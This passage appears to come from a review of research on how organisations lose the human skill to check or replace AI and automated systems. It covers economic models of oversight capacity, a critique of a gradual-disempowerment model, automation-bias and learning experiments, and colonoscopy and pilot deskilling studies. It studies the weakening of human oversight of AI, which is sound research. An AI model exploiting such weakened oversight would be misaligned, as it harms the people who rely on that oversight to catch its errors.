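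This is a sensible choice if only the average matters. Over a long period, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. During breakdowns, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. A benefits office could probably accept more missed errors during breakdowns in exchange for fewer overall, but an air-defence unit could not.

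Gan and Gan therefore distinguish between minimising expected cost and meeting a *floor*, a minimum detection rate that the organisation must be able to achieve even when the checker is down. They take the added cost of a floor from a companion working paper by Li Gan, *Procuring AI Oversight* (2026). The three organisations' costs per period, from worst checker to best, are 1.835, 1.203 and 0.701 in the model's units. A floor of 50% adds nothing for the first two, which already keep enough skill. It adds 0.106 for the one with the best checker, bringing its total to 0.807, still a third less than the cost with the middling checker. On these numbers, an agency buying a checker from outside should buy the best one and also pay for its staff to practise, though there is a danger that it will take the saving and neglect the practice.

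An agency could also bring in outside experts during a breakdown. Gan and Gan allow for this as long as the help arrives before the next decision that matters. A benefits office might cope by rehiring retired investigators, but if every office automated at the same time, few people outside those offices would have kept the skill.

A plan to retrain staff after a breakdown does nothing for the decisions in between. If a share q of skill survives each period and new training takes L periods to have an effect, then

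skill needed at the start = skill required ÷ q^(L−1)

The same calculation applies to the benefits office, since Gan and Gan count departures as part of the loss of skill. Suppose the office needs the equivalent of 20 fully practised investigators, and recruits take three years to become useful. If 15% of staff leave each year and the rest lose 10% of their skill, q is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, and the office needs the equivalent of 20 ÷ 0.765² ≈ 34 fully practised investigators on the day the system fails. It drops below that level within a year of installing the system. If working by hand keeps the remaining staff from losing skill, only departures count, and the office needs the equivalent of about 28. It then drops below that level in the second year.

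Accepting more false alarms can partly make up for missing skill. When the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%, the share of errors that the organisation with the best checker detects at the start of a breakdown rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. In a benefits office, more false alarms mean more honest claimants waiting for their money.

Organisations that bear only part of the harm keep even less skill. With the middling checker, an organisation bearing 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when a breakdown starts, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it. This matters for agencies whose mistakes mainly harm the public.

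Gan and Gan chose these parameters for illustration, and the model fits a monitoring system imperfectly. In the model, staff examine the same cases as the checker, but staff at a benefits office see only the cases the system flags. While the system works, their skill does little to catch the fraud it misses, so the office has even less reason to maintain that skill. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed and that errors don't become more common when it does, but fraudsters might well hear about an outage and take advantage of it. The result also may not hold for an agency that allows fewer than about 2% false alarms and has a checker that catches less than half the errors. In that case, extra evidence can have increasing returns, and a better checker can make human skill more valuable.

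### How much practice a fallback worker needs

In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model a firm whose worker does a task less well than its AI but has to take over when the AI fails. They distinguish *capability* (α), the quality of the AI's output when it works, from *reliability*, the probability that it works. The AI fails with probability π, the worker has skill s, and the firm chooses how much to involve the worker (h, from 0 to 1).

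output when the AI works = α − δ × h × (α − s)

output when the AI fails = s

The parameter δ is how strongly the worker's involvement affects the result. Since the worker is worse than the AI, involvement lowers output today. The firm's reason to pay that price is its effect on skill:

change in skill = (1 − π) × [h × (φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

Here γ is the rate at which idle workers lose skill and φ the rate at which involved ones learn. Skill holds steady when the bracket is zero, which happens at

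h = γ / (φπ + γ)

With the values from one of Singh and colleagues' examples (φ = 0.5, γ = 0.3), a worker needs 57% involvement to maintain their skill if the AI fails 45% of the time. The required involvement rises to 86% at a failure rate of 10% and to 98% at 1%. Failures give the worker practice, so the firm has to provide more practice deliberately when failures are rare.

The firm's incentive moves the other way, because a fallback is worth less when the AI seldom fails. In the same example, where the AI's capability is 0.5, a firm that expects a later failure rate of 35% aims for a worker skill of about 0.25. If it expects 30%, the target falls to about 0.08, which is so low that the firm stops involving workers. The drop is steep partly because of the example's wage curve, but its direction follows from the model's algebra.

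Singh and colleagues disagree with Gan and Gan about which kind of AI progress causes skill loss. In Singh and colleagues' model, when workers can't change jobs, a rise in the AI's future capability has no effect on the firm's investment in skill, because skill matters later only when the AI is down. In Gan and Gan's model, staff also contribute while the checker works, so a better checker replaces part of what they do. An agency could find out which model fits it better by testing whether its investigators add anything while the system is running.

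The model has two periods. In the second, the firm gives its workers no practice because there is no later period to prepare for. An official who expects to move to another post soon has a similar incentive to neglect staff practice.

The firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, who are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level. When workers are free to leave and all employers pay the same wage, people choose jobs partly for the skills they will gain, so the firm may instead give the most practice to its better workers to attract them. Public agencies with fixed pay scales closely resemble this case. But if workers don't respond much to such offers, the freedom to leave reduces investment in skill, because some workers take their skills to another employer.

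Managers should therefore give some work to people even when the AI would do it better. Singh and colleagues list ways to do this, such as requiring staff to complete a number of cases unaided before they get access to the AI, or to commit to a judgement before they see its answer. Gan and Gan would add regular unaided tests and supervised practice for anyone who falls below the minimum, as US nuclear regulators require of reactor operators.

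Getting people to take such work seriously may be hard. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which motivating human overseers costs organisations more as the AI becomes more reliable.

Two assumptions limit how well the fallback model applies to an agency. The model assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI never lose skill, however little they practise, so it leaves out any decline among an agency's best investigators. It also assumes that workers learn from failures, which is why the practice they need rises with the AI's reliability. If they learned only by watching the AI succeed, the amount of practice needed to hold skill steady would be the same at any level of reliability.

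### Whether the loss is irreversible

Some researchers make a stronger claim, that institutions which delegate to AI will eventually be unable to take the work back. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that delegation weakens an institution's ability to contest the AI's decisions, which leads it to delegate more. Below some threshold, rebuilding would need money that institutions prefer to spend on AI or on the latest crisis. Sahoo models capacity, C, as follows:

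next year's C = C × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

In the main scenario, capacity falls to the threshold after 15 to 20 years. With other loss rates, it takes 8 to 50 years. Sahoo treats the same outcome in every scenario as a sign of robustness. But the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can only fall or stay level, and with steady losses it will eventually cross any threshold above zero. The simulation therefore assumes the irreversibility it seems to demonstrate. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a full set of reforms, which this equation can't produce.

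The loss rates have problems too. Sahoo cites *No Temporal Decay in Verbal Short-Term Memory* for a monthly loss of 10–20% in complex cognitive skills, and *Does Top Management Team Diversity Promote or Hamper Foreign Expansion?* for a yearly loss of 10–15% in organisations' ability to adapt. The 8% for delegation matches a figure that Sahoo attributes to a 1989 book tracking the privatisation of British prisons, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992. Readers would need to trace these rates to the original works before using them.

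Sahoo also converts monthly losses of 5–20% into a yearly rate of 8–12%, but even 5% a month compounds to 46% a year. Correcting this error would make the predicted decline faster, so not all of the errors overstate the danger.

Sahoo's historical evidence is a fall in US federal spending on prevention from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, supposedly from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those numbers imply a total federal budget of about $175 billion, but the actual budget was about $2.7 trillion in 2007. Even accurate spending figures would not measure skill.

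Irreversible skill loss is more plausible if rebuilding depends on the experts who are left. Suppose each experienced investigator can train one new one every three years, while 15% of investigators still leave each year. Their number then grows by about 18% a year. An office with 18 investigators is back to 40 in about five years, but one with two needs 18 years, and one with none can't start without outside help. Recovery is therefore much slower if an office waits until few experts remain, and those last few matter far more to recovery than their share of the workload suggests.

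Recovery is much easier in Gan and Gan's model, because an organisation can always buy training. Even the organisation with the best checker detects 71.5% of errors ten periods into a breakdown. The assumption that training can always be bought seems reasonable for skills that other employers also use, but less so for knowledge that only one agency ever had.

### Choosing which abilities to keep

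Even if full recovery is slow, an agency may not need all of its old abilities. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues draw on research in which relying on outside aids is often a sensible adaptation, and on philosophical work against treating unaided performance as the only legitimate benchmark. How people use the AI also affects their later unaided work, so an agency has some control over the effects.

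*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues for matching human involvement to the task, with stricter control where mistakes are serious or hard to undo. By that standard, an agency should maintain more human skill for targeting decisions than for sorting benefit claims. Gan and Gan likewise see no general case for maximising the human share of the work. An agency might need little or no human reserve if it has a second, independent checker or can safely delay its decisions.

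The benefits office needs some staff who can recognise a new kind of fraud, teach others and judge a replacement system, but keeping enough people to work through 2,000 alerts a day by hand would be pointless. Random checks of unflagged claims would give these staff practice on ordinary cases, so the budget for measuring what the system misses would also pay for part of the human fallback.

This approach is weak because an agency can easily cut practice without anyone noticing until the system fails. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

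## Experiments on checking automated advice and learning with it

Models of skill loss assume that people who rely on a system check its output less and learn less. Experiments can test both assumptions, though on a small scale. Some measure how people respond to automated advice. In others, people learn something new with or without AI and are then tested without it.

### Errors of omission and commission

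The early work on automation bias came from aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, asked volunteers to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that also monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right. Volunteers with the computer did worse than those without it. They missed events that the computer did not report (errors of *omission*) and followed recommendations that the instruments contradicted (errors of *commission*).

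In the hypothetical benefits office, an investigator commits an error of commission by pursuing an honest claimant because the system flagged the claim. Missing a fraud that the system didn't flag is an error of omission. Most later experiments test only errors of commission, because participants always receive advice and decide whether to take it. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about missed fraud, which is the harder problem for a monitoring system.

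### Deference and selective adherence

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, argue that researchers should study these biases in government itself, along with the organisational problems that may result. They also ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more often than the expert, so the experiment found no evidence of automation bias. A second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result.

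The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either the algorithm or the expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Following advice when it fits a stereotype is called *selective adherence*. It differs from simple deference to an algorithm, which would lead someone to accept the algorithm's errors about everybody.

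Selective adherence can make a fair system produce unfair results. Suppose the office's system flags 100 honest claimants from each of two ethnic groups, and investigators clear 60 from the majority group but only 40 from the minority. Then 40 honest people from the majority and 60 from the minority face an investigation. An auditor who examined only the software would find that it treated both groups alike.

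The 1,345 Dutch civil servants in the third experiment showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest this was because the experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. Officials were probably more alert to discrimination than usual. That seems plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group from before the scandal. Civil servants might also differ from the general public, or might have given the answers that seemed safest.

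### Why the results disagree

The flight simulator and Dutch experiments reached opposite conclusions partly because they made different comparisons. Skitka and her colleagues compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. The Dutch experiments compared an algorithm with a human adviser, so they can't rule out that people defer too much to both. The Dutch participants also had the contradictory evidence in front of them, whereas the simulator volunteers had to keep looking for it.

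According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure can increase over-reliance, and the type of task and the level of automation indicate whether automation bias or its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, will dominate. The paper's own evidence comes from a US child-abuse hotline whose software sometimes displayed wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The study involved real officials and cases, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. Hotline staff also have other information about a family to compare with the score, while an investigator with less than ten minutes per alert may not have time to look for any.

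Ignoring good advice is also a mistake. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people when they forecast romantic attraction or the popularity of songs. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

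*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public. Participants received advice attributed to an AI or to a human analyst, with high or low confidence, and could change their answers. The cadets changed theirs less often in every condition. The paper suggests that their training may have made them better at judging when to rely on AI, but didn't test this explanation. The finding is hard to interpret on its own, because whether people should keep their answers depends on whether the advice is right. People changed their answers least often after advice from an unconfident human analyst, which the paper interprets as an overall bias towards automation.

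Accepting advice without checking can even be the most accurate policy. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. Someone who always accepts the answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who catches half of the wrong answers, but also rejects one right answer in ten, does slightly better:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%

If the system's accuracy improves to 95%, the person who accepts all its advice is right 95% of the time and the checker only 88%. Checking is then worthwhile only if the errors it catches do much more harm than the ones it introduces. That may well be true of targeting decisions, but less often of routine benefit claims.

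Agencies can't measure deference by counting how often staff agree with the system, because staff may have reached the same conclusion anyway. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who receive algorithmic scores. Its assumptions imply that

agreement = J + (1 − J) × a

where J is the chance that the judge simply follows the score and a is the chance that the judge would have made the same decision unaided. If J is 20% and a is 70%, they agree 76% of the time. The model also allows J to depend on how the researchers designed the experiment, so a rate of deference measured in one experiment may not apply in another, or in a courtroom.

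### Making people think before they accept advice

The most direct remedy for over-reliance is to make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 participants. One design had them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simply explaining the AI's suggestions did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an agency that chose a design by surveying its staff might well pick a less effective one.

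A review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which *What is Human in Judgment?* cites, also found that the most effective designs encourage people to engage critically and verify independently. Other remedies change the working conditions. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites research in which lowering the operator's mental load reduced automation bias. It adds that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and consider more information.

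These remedies take time. If the benefits office made investigators spend an extra two minutes on each of its 2,000 daily alerts, the added work would take about 67 hours a day, the full-time work of more than eight of its 40 investigators. Easing their mental load would also mean giving each investigator fewer alerts. An agency that bought the system to save staff time may be reluctant to do either.

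They also don't help catch fraud that the system misses, because investigators still see only the claims it flags. Laws that require a human to oversee automated decisions have the same limitation if the system selects what the human sees.

### Learning mathematics with AI

Two randomised trials tested whether people learn less when AI does some of the work. The larger, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops.

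The groups differed only in the help they had during practice. Some classes used their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat interface similar to ChatGPT, built on the language model GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, with instructions to give hints and not answers. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the effects on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding them to the average of the group without AI gives these scores:

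| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, although the standard error is compatible with a fall of about 3% to 30%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but had no detectable effect on how well students did on their own in the exam.

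Bastani and colleagues think the main cause was that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" and did less of the thinking themselves. GPT Base could also have taught students the wrong methods, since its reply was right only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, a request for the answer. They think this mattered less because when GPT Base tended to get the logic of a practice problem wrong, students who had used it did not do significantly worse on the matching exam problem.

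The students with GPT Base didn't believe they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. If staff are equally bad at judging their own skills, an agency has to test them without its monitoring system, rather than ask them, to find out whether they could manage without it.

### Learning to program with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a smaller trial with 52 experienced software developers. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python programming library that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

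The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, which is about 15% of the available points (the paper gives 17%). The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations, but with only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. This is worrying for oversight, because people need to be able to find errors to check an AI's work. The developers with AI weren't significantly faster, though they all finished the second task, while four of those without AI did not.

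Scores seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and found six patterns of use. Four people handed all the coding to the AI, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven asked only conceptual questions, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had the AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who asked good questions may simply have been better learners.

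In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers switched to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. An agency that tells its investigators to work some cases without AI may have to check that they do.

AI help doesn't always reduce learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive mathematics hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, although its gains didn't differ significantly from those of the group with human hints. Learners given a hint still have to solve the problem, whereas those using GPT Base could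 ask for the solution.

A monitoring system that only flags suspicious claims is probably closer to GPT Base, because it does the searching for investigators without teaching them how to search. A system that explained what was odd about a claim might teach them more, but the trials did not test one.

### What citizens think of dependence

Citizens may also object to dependence. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed 1,198 people in the UK, using an online panel balanced by sex, age and political affiliation. Each person read three short descriptions of how a government might process tax returns, approve welfare benefits and assess defendants for bail. Some described human officials doing the work, and others an AI system that made it faster and more consistent. A third version added that the state had become dependent on the AI. (Two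 others said that people couldn't challenge its decisions or couldn't understand them.)

After each description, respondents rated their trust in government and their feeling that control was being lost, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Description | Trust in government | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependence | 2.70 | 5.43 |

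The benefits of AI raised trust by half a point, but adding dependence lowered it by one point, to below the level for human officials. In the three versions with a risk, 65.6% to 70.5% of respondents wanted the government to use less AI.

It is hard to say how much of this was a reaction to irreversibility. The dependence text for tax and welfare also described mass layoffs, systematic errors that nobody could explain, and experts warning of danger. The texts about challenging and understanding decisions had almost the same effects on trust and control, so respondents may have been reacting to bad news in general. The effect on trust was also weaker for welfare, at a quarter of a point below human officials, and not statistically significant.

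People seem to suspect that a government depends on AI even when the text they read doesn't mention it. In a pre-test with 301 other respondents, the dependence text increased agreement that the government could no longer function effectively without AI by 1.57 points, and the text that described only benefits increased it by 0.81 points.

The survey measures opinion right after people read a hypothetical story. It provides no evidence on how many agencies are dependent or whether any would struggle to leave their supplier. It does suggest that an agency that admits dependence could lose public trust, which gives officials a reason not to check whether their agency is dependent.

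### From an experiment to an agency

The trials by Bastani and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin measured learning within about an hour or two. Participants were learning something new, so the results are more relevant to an agency's newcomers than to experienced staff whose skills might fade. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that generative AI's effect on learning didn't vary significantly with study length. But even a long university course is much shorter than a career, and Bainbridge's argument is about skills that decline over years.

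The stakes in most of these experiments were low or invented. The teacher in the Dutch experiment was imaginary, so nobody could lose a job if a participant accepted a bad prediction, and Shen and Tamkin paid developers a flat $150 regardless of what they learned. The Turkish exams, however, did count towards students' grades. Real consequences might make officials more careful, but a real caseload could make them less careful, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

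The experiments also tested individuals, while an agency can have one person check another's work. Suppose each of two investigators catches half of the system's false alarms. Together they catch 75% if their mistakes are independent, but only 50% if both trust the same plausible-looking alerts. Colleagues who have all learned the job from one system seem more likely to make the same mistakes, so tests of individual investigators could overestimate how well the whole office would catch the system's errors.

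## Field studies of skill loss after automation

Researchers have looked for skill loss in ordinary work mostly among doctors and airline pilots, whose performance without automation is fairly easy to test.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the large bowel for growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools can raise this rate by marking suspected growths on the screen.

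Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI tool in November and December 2021. The tool was part of a trial in which it switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors who used it on some days worked without it on others. The researchers excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

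Before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

The rate fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts. The study's counts imply these rates for examinations without AI:

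| Centre | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Budzyń and colleagues note that the large falls at Centres 1 and 3 could be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That might explain why the strongest centres fell most, but it wouldn't normally lower the average of all four. Still, the overall result depends heavily on Centre 3. At the other three centres combined, the rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in a simple test.

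A few doctors may also account for much of the result. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, and the men's decline was small enough that it could be due to chance.

### Whether AI caused the fall

The study did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI, so anything else that changed around the end of 2021 could have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggested that a heavier workload rather than AI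 might have lowered detection.

The doctors may not have been much busier overall, though, because the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and screening examinations had stopped. It seems a more serious problem that the patients' median age was three years lower in the second period, since younger people have fewer adenomas. The statistical adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest, so it could have missed age differences within those groups.

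The examinations *with* AI add to this doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, down from 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. In a randomised trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same tool raised detection by about 20%, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have become less attentive whether the tool was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them perform worse without the tool than they used to.

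The speed of the fall is also suspicious. Osmani doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. If detection kept falling by a fifth every three months, after a year the doctors would find adenomas at only about 41% of their original rate. A one-off drop in attention is more plausible, and there is some evidence for it in an experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the image when they used AI. The study that reported the fall had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which might have helped to distinguish hurry from lost skill.

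It is also unclear how much the missed adenomas mattered. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063. But they are rare enough that the data are compatible with a fall of nearly half.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's title, propose that the doctors were reallocating their skill. A doctor who can count on the tool to spot growths may spend more effort on exposing all of the bowel wall, for example. They don't think this is harmful unless hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular work with it switched off. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials to find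 out whether the effect is real.

### What happened when doctors lost the tool again

A Norwegian trial came closer to what an agency would face if it lost its monitoring system. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

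| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were between 24% lower and 12% higher after they lost AI than before they had it. The best estimate from Poland was 31% lower odds, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible.

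Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's authors, think the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so the loss might disappear once the tool is gone. If so, an agency could expect its staff to recover through ordinary work. But the last phase of the Norwegian study lasted months, and an average over that period could hide a bad first few weeks, when an agency would most need its staff to cope.

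Less encouraging explanations could also reconcile the studies. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the tool, perhaps because some disliked it and paid it little attention, and people who don't rely on a tool lose little when it is removed. The Norwegian measure also leaves out growths under 5 millimetres, so it would miss a decline in finding the smallest ones. And three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

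A longer study in Japan found no decline in detection without AI either. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, so ordinary learning could have hidden some skill loss. In their 2026 *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers accept that unmeasured differences between patients may have affected some of their results, and say that the studies of skill loss differ too much to allow a definite conclusion.

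*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors new to endoscopy once they were working independently. Those who had trained with AI had better quality measures than those who had trained without it. This is the opposite of what one would fear for recruits who have only ever worked with AI, but the study covered only six doctors.

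*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish colonoscopy study. Together, the colonoscopy results make a temporary drop in unaided performance plausible, but provide little evidence that a few months of using AI permanently damages an experienced person's skill. They don't show what effect ten years of use would have.

### What airline pilots forget

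Airline pilots have long worked with automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. In one condition, the autopilot was off and the pilots steered by following the computer's instructions. In a harder one, they also lost those instructions and had to work out where to steer from their instruments. In the hardest, they had no automation and had to keep track of the flight in their heads.

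Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots still controlled the aircraft and scanned the instruments well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the aircraft's position was "flat-out intellectual work" and that the more worrying problems appeared in this kind of task.

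Hand-eye skills tend to last once people have learned them well, but recalling procedures and reasoning through steps need regular practice. Automation also removes the reason to practise these mental skills, since a pilot with a moving map doesn't have to work out where the aircraft is. Casner and colleagues suggest that how well pilots retain them may depend on how actively they follow the flight while the computer flies it. They compared levels of automation in a simulator, so they didn't measure how much the same pilots' skills had declined over the years.

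Hand-flying skills can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand, using only basic instrument readings. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a pilot may fly less precisely without making a serious error.

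Haslbeck and Hörmann's subtitle attributes the erosion of these skills to automation, but their comparison can't separate automation from other causes. Long-haul pilots use a lot of automation but also make only a few flights a month, so some of their skill loss might have happened even without an autopilot. This distinction matters less to an agency than to researchers, because the agency's staff would be out of practice either way.

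Pilots may not notice their own decline. In a study described in Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but they performed below the standard for a US airline transport pilot's certificate on every manoeuvre. Students in the Turkish mathematics trial similarly misjudged their own learning after about an hour.

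### Whether required practice helps

US regulators responded with a mixture of advice and minimum requirements. When the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged more manual flying in 2013, it cited a rise in handling errors. A joint government and industry group made a similar recommendation later that year. Gan and Gan also describe two binding rules:

| Staff | Minimum recent practice |
|---|---|
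| Airline pilots | Three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft in the past 90 days |
| Nuclear reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, or 40 hours of supervised work before returning to duty |

Reactor operators must also pass an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies.

The landing rule is probably a poor remedy for the weakness that Casner found. Three landings give a pilot some practice in manual flying, but a pilot can make them without navigating from memory. The requirements for reactor operators look better suited to maintaining thinking skills because they include diagnosing and responding to unusual events.

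There is limited evidence that any of this works. Recent practice correlates with good flying, but Gan and Gan acknowledge that their evidence doesn't establish whether changing the amount of practice alters later unaided performance. In 2016, the Transportation Department's auditors found that the aviation regulator had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. Without a record of who practised and how much, the regulator could hardly tell whether its advice had helped.

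Employers can also discourage practice without meaning to. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* lists restrictive company policies and pilots' fear of being flagged by flight-data monitoring among the causes of declining skill. A benefits office could easily discourage practice too if it ranks investigators by how much fraud they find, because an investigator who works some claims without the system will probably find less that week.

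### When a whole organisation loses a task

An organisation may find that none of its staff can do a task, so they cannot ask a colleague for help as a doctor could. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied an accounting firm whose staff had lost the ability to do a task that software did for them. When the firm no longer had the software, it had to work out again how to do the task.

Of these studies, this one is the closest to an agency's situation, because the firm lost its ability to provide a service. The skills were lost before the software was withdrawn, but the firm had to face the loss only afterward. A study of a single firm can't show how common this is. Accounting also has written standards that staff can relearn from, which fraud investigation largely lacks.

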